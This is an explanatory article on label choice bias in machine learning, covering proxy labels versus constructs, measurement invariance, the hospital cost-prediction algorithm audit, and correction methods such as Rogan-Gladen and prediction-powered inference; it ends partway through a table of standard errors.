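# Detecting label choice bias when the training target is a convenient proxy

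## What label choice bias is and why accuracy checks miss it

Label choice bias is a fault in the variable that a machine-learning model learns to predict. Developers usually train a model on something an organisation has already recorded, such as what a patient cost an insurer, whether the police arrested a defendant again, or which of two chatbot answers an annotator preferred. The record is generally a proxy for what they want to know, such as how ill the patient is or which answer is better. If the relationship between the two differs across groups, a model can predict the record very well and still be unfair or wrong about what the developers wanted to know.

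Social scientists call what they want to measure the construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied the term to computing in *Measurement and Fairness*, with examples such as socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness, which researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can. The proxy label is the recorded variable used in place of the construct. A group is any category of people or texts that someone wants to compare.

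Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues use the term "label choice bias" in their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), a guide to auditing algorithms that grew out of work with hospitals, insurers and technology companies. They report that, in that work, a badly chosen target caused bias far more often than poor prediction of a well-chosen one. This judgement comes from casework rather than a survey, but the cases range from emergency triage to clinic scheduling.

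In work on language models, reward models and automatic judges are two more sources of proxy labels. Developers train a reward model to score AI outputs, usually on records of which answers people preferred, and then use it to train other models. An automatic judge is a language model prompted to grade an answer or choose between two. Both produce scores that stand in for the quality of an answer, which is as hard to observe as health need. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines automatic judges using measurement theory. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) does the same for human annotators, and treats each label as a mixture of the property being judged and the cognitive and social influences on the annotator. A reward model trained on such labels learns those influences along with the property.

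### The formal definition

Write $Y^*$ for the construct, $\tilde{Y}$ for the proxy label and $G$ for the group. The label is free of label choice bias when

$$P(\tilde{Y} \mid Y^*, G) = P(\tilde{Y} \mid Y^*).$$

A label is biased if, among people who are truly alike on the construct, knowing their group still helps to predict their label. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of height on dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. A man and a woman of the same true height therefore tend to have different recorded heights, so recorded height is a biased label for true height.

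*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) gives this condition for labels that the construct causes, as illness causes medical bills. When the label comes earlier in the causal chain, such as a short-term outcome used in place of a long-term one, the paper reverses the condition, so that the construct must not depend on the group, given the label. The first version fits ratings and test answers, which come after the quality or skill they are supposed to reflect.

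Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* credits its general form to Mellenbergh, who stated it for a set of indicators, such as the questions in a personality test. When a single question violates the condition, psychologists call this differential item functioning (DIF). Many of the tests needed for proxy labels therefore already exist, even though the fairness literature on them is recent.

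### Two groups with the same true rate

Suppose that 20% of people in group A and 20% in group B truly have some condition. The label catches 90% of the true cases in group A but only 60% in group B. Among people without the condition it is wrongly positive 5% of the time in both groups. For every 1,000 people in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 200 |
| True cases with a positive label | 180 | 120 |
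| Non-cases with a positive label | 40 | 40 |
| All positive labels | 220 (22%) | 160 (16%) |
| True cases with a negative label | 20 | 80 |

Suppose a model predicts the label perfectly. Measured against the label, its accuracy, sensitivity (the share of positives it finds) and specificity (the share of negatives it gets right) are all 100% in both groups. It is also perfectly calibrated in each group, meaning that among people with a given score, the share with a positive label matches the score. An auditor who has only the labels will find nothing wrong. Yet the model selects 22% of one group and 16% of the other, even though the true rates are equal, and it misses 40% of the true cases in group B and 10% in group A.

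In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment they take from Chouldechova and colleagues. You imagine a model that predicts the proxy without error, then consider what would still worry you. Any remaining concern is usually a problem with the label, which better prediction can't fix.

Because real models make mistakes, an audit can fail a model that is almost right and pass a worse one. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the available data don't help tell cases apart. A model that ignores group would give everyone a score of 19%, the average label rate. That score is almost right, and it correctly treats the groups equally. But a calibration check against the label would show it as three points too low for group A and three points too high for group B. A conscientious developer might then add group membership as an input.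 The scores would become 22% and 16%, and the model would pass the check even though the change had introduced the false gap between the groups.

Mhasawade and colleagues found this pattern in synthetic insurance records, where adding race to a model of medical spending evened out spending at the referral threshold but widened the racial gap in chronic illness. They also simulated 10,000 cases with a known true outcome and several proxies. A model trained on the biased proxy was equally well calibrated for both groups on that proxy, but not on the true outcome.

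Checking accuracy against the label can even make the wrong group look disadvantaged. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, used US census records that show whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. To simulate a construct that income might stand for, such as the pay a person's skills deserve, they switched enough women's labels to positive to match the rate for men. An algorithm then chose up to 200 records to label, one at a time, to improve both accuracy and fairness. Measured against the income labels, the model was more accurate for women than for men and the gap shrank as more records were labeled, but measured against the simulated construct, it was less accurate for women and the gap grew.

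The same reversal appeared with tweets in African American English that annotators had labeled as offensive or not. For each tweet, Li and colleagues kept the label from the available annotator with the largest disparity between dialects. This was a worst case by design, just as the income construct was invented. The experiments establish that the reversal can happen, but not how often it happens in practice.

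More data of the same kind does not fix the problem either. In the experiments of *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), even fairly weak label bias could make it better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training set altogether. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a separate validity check because comparing a model's performance across groups does not address whether the model predicts its intended construct.

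Li and colleagues define label bias in terms of how often the label and the construct agree in each group. In the example, they agree 94% of the time in group A and 88% in group B, so this definition also detects the problem. But it can miss other cases. If the label caught 70% of the true cases in group B and had no false positives there, agreement would be 94% in both groups, even though the label rates would be 22% in group A and 14% in group B. Conditioning on the construct would reveal this difference.

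### Construct gap, unequal error, impact and noise

A label can fail to meet the definition in two ways, which need different remedies. One is a construct gap, where the label measures something other than the intended target. Obermeyer and colleagues give the example of clinics that predict which patients will miss an appointment. The clinic cares about patients who choose not to come, but the record also includes those who could not get there. More careful record-keeping would not help, because the record already shows correctly who missed an appointment. The gap makes the label biased, rather than just imprecise, because obstacles to attendance are more common in some groups than in others.

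In the other case, the label measures the right thing, but with errors that differ by group. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood from light passing through the skin. Li and colleagues cite a study in which it missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A model trained on those readings has the right target, so a better instrument would solve the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues use "label choice bias" only for wrong targets and treat the oximeter separately, but the formal definition covers both. The two problems also occur together. Promotions, for example, are a loose proxy for skill, and managers' prejudices may distort them further.

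Impact is a real difference between groups in the construct. *Comparing Frequentist and Bayesian Methods for Factorial Invariance with Latent Distribution Heterogeneity* gives the example of mathematics students, who will outscore psychology students on a mathematics test because they know more mathematics. It contrasts this with a verbal reasoning test that includes an analogy about the American football player Joe Montana. More women than men may get that question wrong because they don't know who he is, which has nothing to do with verbal ability. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, begin their account of the testing industry's methods with this distinction, which they present as a need to compare the comparable.

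Label rates alone do not separate impact from bias. The 16% label rate in group B would also arise if the label worked exactly as well there as in group A and the true rate were about 13%. Equal label rates don't rule out bias either. If the true rate in group B were 30% and the label still caught only 60% of cases, the label rate would be 21.5%, close to group A's 22%, and the label rates would hide almost all of a real ten-point difference.

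Random label noise is error that affects both groups equally. If the label identified 75% of true cases in each group, both groups in the example would have a label rate of 19%, so the label would be worse but would not create a false gap. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish uniform noise from error that depends on the true class (say, more missed cases than false alarms) and from error that depends on the group, which epidemiologists call differential misclassification. Noise that is equal across groups can still shrink real differences. With group A's error rates in both groups, true rates of 30% and 20% would appear as 30.5% and 22%, which keeps the groups in the same order but narrows the gap from 10 percentage points to 8.5.

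### Why someone must state the construct first

Whether a label is biased depends on what it is supposed to stand for. The census label is a reasonable record of income but a biased record of what people's skills deserve. Li and colleagues conclude that label bias "cannot be determined on the basis of data alone", which follows from the definition, since there is no equation to test without $Y^*$. Zieky (2003) makes the same point about exam questions in *A DIF Primer*. Women may find a question on breast cancer easier than men of equal overall knowledge do. The question is fair in a licensing exam for nurses, because every nurse ought to know the answer, but it might not be fair in a test of general knowledge.

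Obermeyer and colleagues suggest starting from the decision that the score informs. When they studied emergency triage at a large academic medical centre, the decision was who should see a doctor first, but the existing index relied partly on how many resources a patient would probably use. So they asked emergency physicians and experienced nurses which conditions they would not want to miss, and turned the list into diagnoses and laboratory results that they could find in the records. Sometimes people will disagree on the construct. Jacobs and Wallach regard such disagreements as disputes about values, which people should discuss openly instead of leaving them hidden in the mathematics. For example, no statistical test can determine whether a good chatbot answer has to be in standard English. If it does, lower marks for an answer in dialect may be correct; otherwise, they may reflect bias.

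Groups need to be defined with the same care. Psychologists developed their methods for human test-takers, so applying them to language models requires deciding what takes the test-taker's place, as van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*. When a judge marks answers, the natural choice is the answer, and its group may be the language or dialect of the text, the prompt condition that produced it, or the family of AI models that wrote it. There is impact if one family really writes better answers, and bias if the judge gives different marks to equally good answers from different families. In other studies the groups are still made up of people, such as the users who ask the questions or the people a text describes.

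### The evidence at hand

Once the construct and the groups are fixed, the choice of check depends mostly on what data exist besides the label. For cases with no such data, *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) proposes varying the label's assumed error rates to see when a conclusion no longer holds. On two criminal justice data sets that used arrest as a proxy for offending, even small biases in the label could put the original fairness findings in doubt. Richer data allow more direct checks, each of which requires its own assumption.

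| Evidence at hand | Check it allows | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Outside measures of the construct | Compare groups on those measures at equal model scores | The outside measures are less biased than the label |
| Gold-standard subsample | Estimate the label's sensitivity and specificity in each group | The gold standard is close to the construct in every group |
| Many items | Match cases on the construct and test single items, or test the whole set for invariance | Enough items are free of DIF to serve as anchors |
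| Several raters | Estimate each rater's severity and whether it shifts with the group | Raters overlap on enough cases and do not all share one bias |
| Matched pairs | Change only the group marker and compare the two labels | The change leaves the construct untouched |
| A single label only | Find how unequal the errors must be to overturn the conclusion | Someone can defend a plausible range of error rates |

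## Comparing groups on outside measures of the construct

A hospital that trains a model on medical bills usually has other evidence of how ill its patients are, such as diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. An auditor can use this evidence to check whether the bills are a good measure of illness. If two groups of patients get the same scores from the model but one group is sicker, the bills may be a biased label for illness. Researchers used this method to uncover the best-known case of label choice bias, in an algorithm that helped American hospitals decide which patients should get extra care.

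### The steps of an audit

In their playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues describe a procedure that an organisation can follow with its own records. In outline:

1. Write down the ideal target, meaning what the score should measure given the decision it informs.
2. Find out which variable the algorithm actually predicts.
3. Collect other measures of the ideal target.
4. Compare the groups on those measures among people with equal scores.
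5. Retrain the model on labels closer to the ideal target and repeat the comparison.

Finding out what an algorithm predicts can take some work. In the playbook's main example, the head of a population health team describes a "risk engine" that picks out patients who need attention. Only the developer's promotional material shows that "risk" means a patient's medical costs over the next year. When asked how it uses the score, the team explains that it offers extra help to patients whose health is likely to get worse, so the ideal target is health needs that extra help could meet.

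The playbook lists several other mismatches of this kind. Hospitals use a physical mobility score to decide whether a patient can go home, but the decision should depend on whether the patient can live there without help, which is harder on a low income. Models described as predicting the onset of a disease often predict when a billing code for it will first appear, which depends partly on the patient's doctor and insurance. An auditor can list such mismatches without any statistics and use the list to decide where to look first.

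The auditor sorts people by score into bins, such as percentiles, and plots the average of an outside measure in each bin, with a separate line for each group. If the lines coincide, the groups have the same average need at each score. If they separate, one group has greater average need at the same score. Where a cut-off decides who gets help, the auditor can also test the difference between groups at that score. An organisation that hasn't recorded race can estimate it from surnames and addresses, which works better for group averages than for individuals.

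Plotting the predicted variable on the vertical axis gives the ordinary calibration check. Obermeyer and colleagues run this check first because it can reveal that a model predicts its target poorly in one group, though it can't reveal that the target was badly chosen.

### The hospital algorithm that predicted costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used algorithm through the records of a large academic hospital. It compared two groups of insured patients, 6,079 who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white and no other race or ethnicity. Each year the algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to score every patient. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a care management programme, which offered dedicated nurses and extra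 appointments. Primary care doctors received information on anyone above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enrol them.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both races. At the median score, costs over the next year averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

At equal scores, Black patients were in worse health than white patients. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier clinical research,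 the researchers estimate that these two gaps imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively. The programme might have distorted the comparison by improving the health of the people it enrolled, so the researchers also checked that it had no large effect on these measures.

The model could predict costs accurately and still misjudge health because less was spent on Black patients than on White patients with similar health. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. The gap was $1,144 when the specific illnesses were held constant. Black patients also had lower spending on surgery and specialists and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis. The paper suggests several possible reasons, including transport, competing demands from jobs and children, distrust of doctors, and discrimination, but doesn't separate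 their effects. A model that predicts spending accurately will reproduce the gap whatever its causes.

To see how this affected enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure is higher than a better algorithm would produce. The swap uses the illnesses patients turned out to have, which an algorithm would have to predict, and it only moves Black patients in and white patients out. Even a fair score would be imprecise, so it would leave some very sick Black patients below the cutoff and some fairly healthy white patients above it.

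### Retraining on other labels

A more realistic estimate comes from an experiment in which the researchers changed only the label. They trained three models on two-thirds of the records, again without race, and tested them on the remaining third. One model predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The results below are for patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

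| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group, but the group's share of all costs fell from 16.5% to 12.1%. Obermeyer and colleagues regard that loss as small, though it might matter to a hospital that wanted only to find its most expensive patients. The group's share of avoidable costs fell by only half a percentage point. That comparison is more relevant to the programme, which works mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital.

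Everything except the label stayed the same, so the label must have changed the racial make-up of the group. The experiment can't show which label is best, because someone still has to decide whether the programme is for people with high costs, preventable emergencies or many illnesses.

The doctors who made enrolment decisions did little to correct the scores. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. That difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have made the enrolled group 26.9% Black.

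The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million insured patients. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a new label that combined predicted costs with predicted health, while keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

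### Why equal scores need not mean equal need

If the groups differ on the construct, noise in the label alone can produce a gap between them at equal scores, even when the label is unbiased.

Suppose a test measures some skill with random error, and the typical size of the error is the same for everyone. The average true score is 0 in group A and 1 in group B. One person from each group scores 2. Both scored above their group's average, so both were probably a little lucky. But a score of 2 is further above the average in group A, so the person from group A was probably luckier.

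Kelley's formula, an old result in test theory, says by how much. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, uses it to compare people from different groups who have the same score:

$$E(T \mid S, G) = \mu_G + \rho_G (S - \mu_G).$$

Here $T$ is the true score, $S$ is the observed score and $\mu_G$ is the group's average. The reliability $\rho_G$ is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true differences and not from error. With a reliability of 0.8 in both groups, a score of 2 gives

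$$\text{Group A: } 0 + 0.8 \times (2 - 0) = 1.6, \qquad \text{Group B: } 1 + 0.8 \times (2 - 1) = 1.8.$$

The test gives equally skilled people the same score on average in both groups. Yet an auditor who compared people with equal scores would conclude that people in group B had to be more skilled than people in group A to get the same score.

When the test is equally reliable in both groups, the gap is the difference between the group averages multiplied by $1 - \rho$, where $\rho$ is the reliability. It disappears if the averages are the same or the test is perfectly reliable. The gap may be small in practice. With a reliability of 0.7 and averages half a standard deviation apart, it is 0.15 standard deviations, and Sočan tentatively treats anything under 0.2 as negligible.

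When the groups' reliabilities differ, the gap between them depends on the score. In Sočan's example, more educated people had a higher average on a resilience questionnaire, but their scores were less reliable (0.79 against 0.84). Up to about 33 points out of 40, the corresponding formula gave them a higher expected resilience than less educated people with the same score. Above that, the order reversed. The gap exceeded 0.2 standard deviations only at scores of 12 or less.

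The same thing happens with labels that have only two values. Suppose a label catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of non-cases in every group. If 30% of one group and 20% of another have the condition, 89% of positive labels are correct in the first group and 82% in the second. The error rates are the same, but a positive label is better evidence of the condition in the group where the condition is more common.

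The hospital's patients fit this pattern too. Black patients had an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.20 for white patients. So even if the score had measured illness without bias but with some error, Black patients would have been sicker than white patients at the same score.

Whether noise could have produced the whole gap depends on whether errors add to the illness count or scale with it. If they add, as the formula assumes, and reliability is equal across groups, noise could account for at most 0.7 conditions, even if the score contained no information about health. The gap at the 97th percentile was 1.0. But illness counts are skewed, and errors may scale with the count. In proportional terms, Black patients had 58% more conditions overall and 26% more at the 97th percentile, so noise could explain the whole gap. The gap at equal scores therefore does not settle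 whether cost is a biased label.

Lasting differences in spending between equally ill people are a more serious source of noise than accidents that raise a patient's bills for a year. The algorithm can't predict such accidents, and they tend to average out among patients with the same predicted costs. But some patients live closer to a clinic or see specialists sooner, and an algorithm can learn this from their past claims. Even if these differences had nothing to do with race, they would cause the group with worse average health to be sicker at equal scores.

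### Two directions of conditioning

The audit holds the score fixed and compares the construct. Writing $S$ for the score, it checks whether

$$E(Y^* \mid S, G) = E(Y^* \mid S).$$

This is a form of prediction invariance, which means that a given score predicts the same thing in every group. Measurement invariance, the condition for an unbiased label, instead compares labels across groups at the same level of the construct. Psychologists have used both as definitions of an unbiased test. Under Cleary's 1968 definition, a college entrance test is unbiased if students with the same score go on to get the same average grades, whatever their group. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, suspect that the two definitions coexisted for so long because many people thought they were more or less the same.

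The psychologist Roger Millsap proved that if the construct is a single ability that drives both the test and the outcome, and the groups differ in that ability, the test normally can't both measure everyone in the same way and predict the outcome with the same equation for every group. His *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) sets out when a test that measures everyone in the same way will need different equations for different groups.

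In the example with groups A and B, subtracting 0.25 points from everyone in group A would make the test pass the comparison at equal scores. A person in group A who now scores 2 would have scored 2.25 before, and 0.8 × 2.25 is 1.8, the same as in group B. The gap closes at every other score as well. But the test would now penalise everyone in group A. Borsboom and colleagues point out that a test designer could get the same result by adding questions biased against the lower-scoring group. This is one of their reasons for defining bias in terms of measurement.

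Another reason is that the apparent direction of bias can depend on whether people are matched on the test or on the outside measure. Suppose job performance also reflects the skill in the example, with its own random error and a reliability of 0.8. Among people who score 2 on the test, those in group A average 1.6 on the job and those in group B average 1.8, so the test seems biased in favor of group A. Among people who score 2 on the job, those in group A average 1.6 on the test and those in group B average 1.8, so the test now seems biased against group A, even though both gaps come only from random error.

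Real data contain both problems at once. In *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) analysed the school grades, first-year college grades and SAT scores of students at 176 American colleges and universities. Earlier research had found that college entrance tests like the SAT predict higher college grades for ethnic minority students than they go on to get, which looks like bias in their favour. After the researchers allowed for measurement error, nearly a quarter of the statistically significant differences between groups in the level of predicted grades were no longer significant. Some of this change may have occurred because correcting for measurement error usually makes estimates less certain.

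Culpepper and colleagues also tested for measurement bias and found it in the opposite direction. Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower on the SAT mathematics test than white students with the same underlying ability. To estimate that ability, the researchers had to assume that at least one of the other measures was unbiased.

The same conflict arises when we count errors at a cut-off. In emergency triage, missing a critical condition is much worse than assessing someone too soon, so Obermeyer and colleagues checked how many critical conditions the existing index caught. It did much better for white patients than for Black patients. But Borsboom and colleagues prove that even a test that treats equally able people equally will have different sensitivities in groups with different average ability.

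In the example, suppose that anyone with a true score above 1 is able, and that the pass mark is also 1. If true scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, the test passes 85% of the able people in group B but only 78% of those in group A. Able people in group A more often have true scores just above 1, where a small error in the test score is enough to fail them. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrects the original result for groups with unequal spreads and extends it to many distributions besides the bell curve. An auditor who finds a gap in sensitivity therefore needs to check whether one group's cases were closer to the borderline.

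### Why the spending gap survives

The hospital study also made the reverse comparison, looking at spending among patients with the same number of chronic conditions. This is closer to the definition of label choice bias, with the number of conditions standing in for the construct and spending as the label.

The count is noisy as well, so Kelley's formula applies again. Since Black patients were sicker on average, a Black patient with a given count was probably slightly sicker than a white patient with the same count. If spending depended only on illness, this noise would make Black patients cost slightly more at the same count, but they cost 1,801 dollars less. Noise therefore can't explain the gap, and the gap between patients who are truly equally ill is probably larger than 1,801 dollars.

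| Comparison | Expected from noise alone | Found by Obermeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Illness at equal risk scores | Black patients sicker | Black patients sicker (4.8 against 3.8 conditions at the 97th percentile) |
| Spending at equal illness | Black patients cost more | Black patients cost 1,801 dollars less a year |

The evidence for a biased label therefore comes mainly from the spending comparison. The gap in illness at equal scores shows how the bias may have affected patients, though noise probably contributed to the gap. Comparing average spending without accounting for illness would have been misleading. Average spending was higher for Black patients, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540 for White patients, because they were sicker on average, which more than offset the lower spending on them at equal levels of illness.

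This argument assumes that the count of conditions is equally reliable for both races. If its reliability is 0.8 for white patients, the formula gives a white patient with a recorded count of 4 an expected true count of 3.44. A Black patient with the same recorded count has an expected true count of 3.58 if the reliability is also 0.8 for Black patients, but 3.37 if it is only 0.7. In the second case, noise in the count would hide the fact that these Black patients have fewer conditions on average than the white patients they are compared with, and this difference in health would account for some of the lower spending on them.

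Unequal reliability threatens the average gap much less. If errors cancel out within each group, low reliability means that Black patients with high recorded counts are healthier than their counts suggest, and those with low counts are sicker. At the Black average of 1.9 recorded conditions, a Black patient's expected true count is 1.9 whatever the reliability, while a white patient's is 1.76. So at typical counts, noise still biases the comparison against the finding.

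### When the outside measures are biased

Errors that don't cancel out are more serious. A patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so the barriers that reduce spending on Black patients may also leave some of their illnesses unrecorded. The playbook classifies billing codes for new diseases as a high-risk label for this reason, even though its own audit relies on diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that the health measures they used are much less biased than costs.

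An outside measure that shares the label's bias tends to hide that bias. Suppose that, at a given score, Black patients actually have 5 chronic conditions on average and white patients have 4. If the records capture 76% of Black patients' conditions and 95% of white patients' conditions, both groups will appear to have 3.8, and the audit will find no gap. Such a finding is only as reliable as the outside measure. A gap that appears despite this kind of bias is more convincing, because the true gap must be larger.

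The same reasoning strengthens the spending comparison. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, a Black patient with three recorded conditions is likely to be sicker than a white patient with three, and the shortfall in spending on equally ill patients is larger than it looks. Errors in the records could explain the shortfall only if they overstated the illness of Black patients. That is less likely because, across the whole sample, Black patients had higher blood sugar, more anaemia and worse kidney test results, although average cholesterol was almost the same.

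Laboratory results also have gaps, because they exist only for people who came in for a test. Obermeyer and colleagues recommend using as many outside measures as possible, which helps most when the measures go wrong for different reasons. A blood test, for instance, mostly avoids the doctor's judgement that a diagnosis depends on, but both require the patient to reach a clinic. In criminal justice, checking a model that predicts arrests against convictions would add little, because a conviction usually begins with an arrest.

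Missing results can also distort the retrained model. One organisation that worked with Obermeyer and colleagues wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with high blood sugar. The usual approach would have been to train a model on all patients and count anyone without a test result as not having high blood sugar, so people who couldn't get to a doctor would have looked healthy. The organisation instead trained its model only on people who had taken the test, then used it to score everyone else. It planned to send home testing kits to the untested people with the highest scores, so that they could be tested without visiting a clinic. In early results, these people came disproportionately from poorer neighbourhoods and racial minorities. If the organisation also sent kits to a random sample of patients, it would have a gold-standard subsample against which to check its existing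 records.

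## Checking labels against a gold-standard subsample

A gold-standard label is a more expensive measurement that people accept as close to the construct, such as a home blood test, a specialist's review of a patient's chart or an expert panel's verdict on a chatbot's answer. Organisations can rarely afford one for every case, but a random sample from each group is enough to estimate how often the proxy label is wrong in that group. An auditor can then estimate how much of a gap between groups comes from the proxy label, and correct for it.

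### How errors in the label create a gap

A group's label rate includes the true cases that the label catches and the non-cases that it wrongly flags. Write $\pi_g$ for the true rate in group $g$, $Se_g$ for the label's sensitivity and $Sp_g$ for its specificity. The label rate is

$$p_g = Se_g\,\pi_g + (1 - Sp_g)(1 - \pi_g).$$

Subtracting the true rate from both sides leaves the error:

$$p_g - \pi_g = (1 - Sp_g)(1 - \pi_g) - (1 - Se_g)\,\pi_g = d_g.$$

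This is the share of the group with a false positive label minus the share with a false negative label, or the signed error. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, use the same expression for the mistakes of people who check AI answers. Taking the difference between two groups gives

$$(p_A - p_B) - (\pi_A - \pi_B) = d_A - d_B.$$

The label therefore distorts the gap between the groups by exactly the difference in their signed errors. In the running example, the true rate is 20% in both groups. Per 1,000 people, group A has 40 false positives and 20 false negatives, so its signed error is +2 percentage points. Group B has 40 false positives and 80 false negatives, so its signed error is −4 points. The difference is 6 points, which is the whole gap between the label rates of 22% and 16%.

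A label can do harm even when its signed errors are equal across groups. If the label wrongly flagged 100 people in group B instead of 40, the signed error there would be +2 points, the same as in group A. Both groups would have a label rate of 22%, and the gap would correctly be zero. But the label would still miss 80 true cases in group B and only 20 in group A, and a model trained on it would learn to miss the same people. The signed error is enough for comparing group rates, but an auditor also needs the sensitivity and specificity if the label will be used to train a model.

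### Correcting the rates with known error rates

Solving the first equation for the true rate gives a correction that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

$$\hat{\pi}_g = \frac{p_g + Sp_g - 1}{Se_g + Sp_g - 1}.$$

The numerator removes the false positives that the label would produce if nobody had the condition. The denominator then scales up what is left to make up for missed cases. With each group's own error rates, the correction recovers the truth:

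$$\text{Group A: } \frac{0.22 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.20, \qquad \text{Group B: } \frac{0.16 - 0.05}{0.60 - 0.05} = 0.20.$$

An auditor who combines the two groups finds that the label identifies 300 of 400 true cases, a pooled sensitivity of 75%. Correcting both groups' rates with that figure gives 24.3% in group A and 15.7% in group B. The false gap grows from 6 points to 8.6 because the correction divides both rates by the same 0.70, which widens any difference between them. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the correction within each group and allows overall error rates only where the analyst can assume that error rates don't differ between groups.

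The assumption that error rates are equal across groups is hard to check with a small audit. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* advises combining the samples of groups whose error rates look similar, so that fewer gold-standard labels are needed. But suppose the label's sensitivity is 90% in one group and 80% in the other, and the audit has found 32 true cases in each. A standard test would detect the difference only about one time in five, so the lack of a significant difference is weak grounds for pooling.

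### Prediction-powered inference and the difference estimator

In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, a way to combine many machine predictions with a few gold-standard labels. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that for an average it has the same formula as a tool that survey statisticians have had since the 1970s. They often had a cheap figure for everyone in a population, such as an administrative record, and a costly one for a sample. The difference estimator averages the cheap figure over everyone and then adds the average amount by which it fell short in the sample. For group $g$, with $N_g$ cases in all and a random sample $s_g$ of $n_g$ cases that also have a gold-standard label $Y_i$, it is

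$$\hat{\pi}_g = \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i=1}^{N_g} \tilde{Y}_i + \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in s_g} (Y_i - \tilde{Y}_i).$$

The first term is the label rate, and the second is the estimated signed error with its sign reversed. The method therefore subtracts 2 points in group A and adds 4 in group B, which gives 20% in both. It doesn't need the label's sensitivity or specificity, and it works however inaccurate the label is, as long as the gold-standard subsample is random.

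The auditor has to compute a separate correction for each group. If the groups are the same size and the auditor pools all the audited cases, the average signed error is −1 point. Adding 1 point to both groups gives 23% and 17%, and the gap stays at 6 points. Mozer proves that the bias left by a pooled correction depends only on the difference between the groups' average errors, so extra gold-standard labels won't reduce it. The proof concerns randomised experiments, where the groups are the treated and untreated participants. For example, a new writing course might lead students to write essays that a language model scores more accurately, and the change in scoring would look like an effect of the course. Survey statisticians routinely estimate separately within subpopulations, but Mozer finds that work on prediction-powered inference rarely recommends this and usually presents a single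 correction for the whole sample. The rule also holds when the groups are AI systems, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tests the average error separately for each system.

Replacing the proxy label with the gold-standard label only where one exists removes only part of the false gap. If the audit covers 10% of each group, this replacement removes 10% of the gap and leaves 5.4 points.

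| Method | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy label, uncorrected | 22% | 16% | 6 |
| Rogan-Gladen, pooled sensitivity | 24.3% | 15.7% | 8.6 |
| Prediction-powered, pooled correction | 23% | 17% | 6 |
| Either method within each group | 20% | 20% | 0 |

### Precision when the label is weak

Both methods give the right answer on average when applied within groups, but their precision can differ a great deal. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that in large samples prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance whenever the label is imperfect but better than chance. They also study a tuned version, PPI++, which relies less on the proxy label when that label is less informative. For yes-or-no labels, the best tuning gives the lowest variance possible with these data. Mozer equates PPI++ with another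 survey method, the generalised regression estimator.

The table applies their formulas to the running example. It assumes a random sample of 200 gold-standard labels in each group and enough proxy labels to estimate the label rates almost exactly.

| Standard error, in percentage points | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-standard labels alone | 2.8 | 2.8 |
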